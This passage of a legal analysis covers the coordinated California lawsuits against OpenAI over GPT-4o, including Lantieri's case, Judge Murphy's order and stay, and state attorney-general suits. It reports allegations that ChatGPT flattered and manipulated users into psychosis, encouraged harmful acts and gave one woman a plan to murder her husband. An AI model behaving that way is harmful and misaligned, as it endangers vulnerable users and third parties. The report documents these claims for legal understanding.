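Whether Lantieri can make the same argument depends on how she was injured. If GPT-4o encouraged the act that hurt her, or failed to respond when she described the danger, her lawyers could rely on that exchange even if the cause of her psychosis stayed in dispute. If she was hurt hours after her last message, in a way she and GPT-4o had never discussed, they would have to argue over what caused the psychosis.

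Irwin's case is a more direct test of whether a chatbot can make a healthy person ill. A clean medical history would take away one of OpenAI's best arguments, though it would not rule out coincidence or an undiagnosed illness. Irwin's 63 days of hospital care should have produced detailed records.

A diagnosis could strengthen a plaintiff's failure-to-warn claim. If ChatGPT had warned people with bipolar disorder that long conversations could worsen mania, Lines would have known that the warning applied to him. A user with no psychiatric history might have ignored it. If Lantieri had no diagnosis, her lawyers would do better to argue for a warning addressed to everyone that describes signs a relative could recognize.

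The California Supreme Court held in *Seely v. White Motor* (1965) that strict liability does not cover purely financial losses, so Brooks may struggle to recover money he lost while pursuing his discovery unless he also proves a personal injury. Lantieri alleges severe physical injuries, which strict liability does cover if ChatGPT is a product.

Length of use is a weaker basis for comparison. Lantieri's five weeks of use fall between Chesterton's nine days and the longer histories in some other suits, but a person can send more messages in a few sleepless days than in a month of ordinary use. Her message count and the hours at which she wrote would be better measures of her exposure.

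### The petition to coordinate the California suits

California allows one judge to handle related suits filed in different counties. On November 14, 2025, the plaintiffs in the seven suits filed on November 6 asked for one judge to handle their cases and the Raine family's. They argued that all eight cases involved GPT-4o, nearly identical defendants, and deaths or injuries that arose in or after April 2025.

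The flattering update and the memory feature both came out that month. If Lantieri's five weeks came earlier, evidence about those changes would help her less than it helps the original plaintiffs.

The petition estimated that preparing the eight cases would require testimony from at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. Questioning the same 20 employees separately in every case would take 160 sessions instead of 20. The petition also warned that judges in different counties could reach opposite conclusions about the same product.

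Its main precedent was *McGhan Medical v. Superior Court* (1992), which involved about 600 breast implant cases. A trial judge had refused to coordinate them because the implants, manufacturers and injuries differed. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that shared preparation would still be more efficient. The ChatGPT suits have more in common, since they concern one company's model, though OpenAI revised it several times.

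OpenAI and Altman supported the petition. Coordination spares a defendant from answering the same questions in several courts, and one favorable ruling can weaken many claims. The Raine family and First County Bank, which represents Suzanne Adams's estate, opposed it. The order doesn't give their reasons, but both had grounds to worry about delay and loss of control. The Raines had sued ten weeks before the seven petitioners. The bank's case is unusual because Adams never used ChatGPT and her estate also sued Microsoft.

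### The February order and the stay

Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court heard the petition on January 30, 2026, and granted it in a written order on February 3. The order covers 12 cases: the original eight, plus First County Bank, DeCruise, Jacquez and Gray. Murphy declined to include a thirteenth, brought by Taylor Rose Knowlton, because he had no record that the lawyers had given proper notice of it, and he left that question for the next judge.

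Press reports give different totals for the coordinated cases. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 after the hearing, perhaps because it includes Knowlton. Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (March 2026) refers to an "initial batch of 10 actions." The written order is the best evidence of what Murphy decided, but it can't show how many cases have joined or left since.

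Murphy stayed, or paused, all 12 cases until a coordination trial judge took over. During the stay, nobody could file motions about evidence or pursue challenges to the complaints. Lawyers who had already begun exchanging evidence still had to discuss their disagreements in good faith. OpenAI had separately asked for a stay, with a hearing set for February 19, but the order made that request unnecessary.

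Murphy recommended San Francisco as the site. The Judicial Council, which sets policy for California's courts, then ordered the cases to be coordinated there, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*.

### What coordination merges, and what it doesn't

Coordination puts the suits before one judge, who can arrange for lawyers to share documents, question witnesses once and argue common legal issues together. Schulman could decide whether ChatGPT is a product, whether the First Amendment protects its replies, and whether an expert may tell jurors that a chatbot can cause psychosis. The petition called disputes over expert testimony "virtually inevitable." Excluding such an opinion as speculative could badly damage every claim that depends on it, including those supported by strong chat logs.

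Coordination keeps the claims separate, unlike a class action, in which a few people represent a large group. Each plaintiff must prove their own injuries, what caused them and how much money they should receive. A verdict for Irwin would not establish what caused Brooks's delusions, and a psychiatrist would still have to study each person's medical records.

A judge may choose one or a few of the cases to go to trial first, and both sides can use the results to estimate what the others are worth. The Los Angeles social media litigation worked this way, and its first trial produced the verdict against Meta and Google. An early loss for OpenAI could encourage settlements, while a plaintiff's loss over medical causation could lower the value of similar claims.

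### Has Lantieri's case been added?

The 12 cases in Murphy's order can't include Lantieri's, because she sued the following month. Searches found no later order adding her case and no entry in the court's docket showing whether it was added, so its status is unconfirmed.

Lantieri's suit looks like a natural candidate for the coordinated proceeding, since she sued in the same court over the same model. To add a new case, though, a party has to ask, and others can object. Paul Hebert's lawyers filed his suit in May 2026 as related to the proceeding, according to Tech Observer, but that doesn't by itself make it part of the proceeding.

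MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) describes the litigation as being against OpenAI and Microsoft. That doesn't show that the proceeding includes Lantieri or Chesterton, because First County Bank's suit, which was in the February order, already named Microsoft.

Joining would give Lantieri's lawyers access to shared evidence about how OpenAI tested GPT-4o and what Microsoft knew. They would probably have to let other lawyers lead the work on common questions, and she might wait longer for her trial. If her case stayed outside, her lawyers would have more control but would have to gather much of that evidence themselves. Another judge could also disagree with Schulman about whether ChatGPT is a product.

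### Progress since the order

In the latest development found, MLex reported on August 4, 2026, that Schulman had approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs. He appointed four co-lead lawyers, one liaison lawyer to communicate with the court and the other side, and a six-member steering committee. The plaintiffs' lawyers had jointly proposed the arrangement. Schulman said he would restructure the team if its members failed to cooperate, a reasonable precaution since some plaintiffs had opposed coordination.

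Murphy's stay was to last until a coordination trial judge took over, so it should have ended by then, though Schulman could have imposed limits of his own. Searches found no ruling on a demurrer, no trial date and no settlement in the proceeding. The names of the lead lawyers and the current number of cases are unconfirmed. Six months after the order, the plaintiffs were still organizing their side, which suggests that the main legal questions were some way from being decided.

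On October 16, 2026, Tech Justice Law announced three more suits in San Francisco, which it expected to join the coordinated proceeding. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. The plaintiffs in the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, survived and say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT caused psychosis. Hill, like Ms. A, had wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died. Lawyers for Hill and Works say both are recovering, which could help show that the illness was temporary but wouldn't identify its cause.

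In November, another suit alleged that ChatGPT fueled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and gave her a "personalized plan" to murder him, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. Like the Adams case, this suit concerns danger to someone other than the user.

### The states' suits

State attorneys general are suing OpenAI to enforce consumer protection law rather than to compensate one injured user. The Florida Attorney General's Office filed the first such suit on June 1, 2026, saying it was acting in the public interest. It wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, a court order changing OpenAI's conduct, damages and the company's profits from the alleged wrongdoing, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. On October 14, eight more attorneys general sued, alleging that OpenAI presented ChatGPT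 as safe, especially for children, when it was not, Tech Policy Press reported that month in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. A state can win penalties for deceiving the public without proving that ChatGPT made a particular person ill, and proving that is the hardest part of Lantieri's case. If the states win, judges could order changes that protect users everywhere, and documents that become public could help her lawyers. But civil penalties ordinarily go to the government, so she would still need her own verdict or settlement to recover her medical costs.
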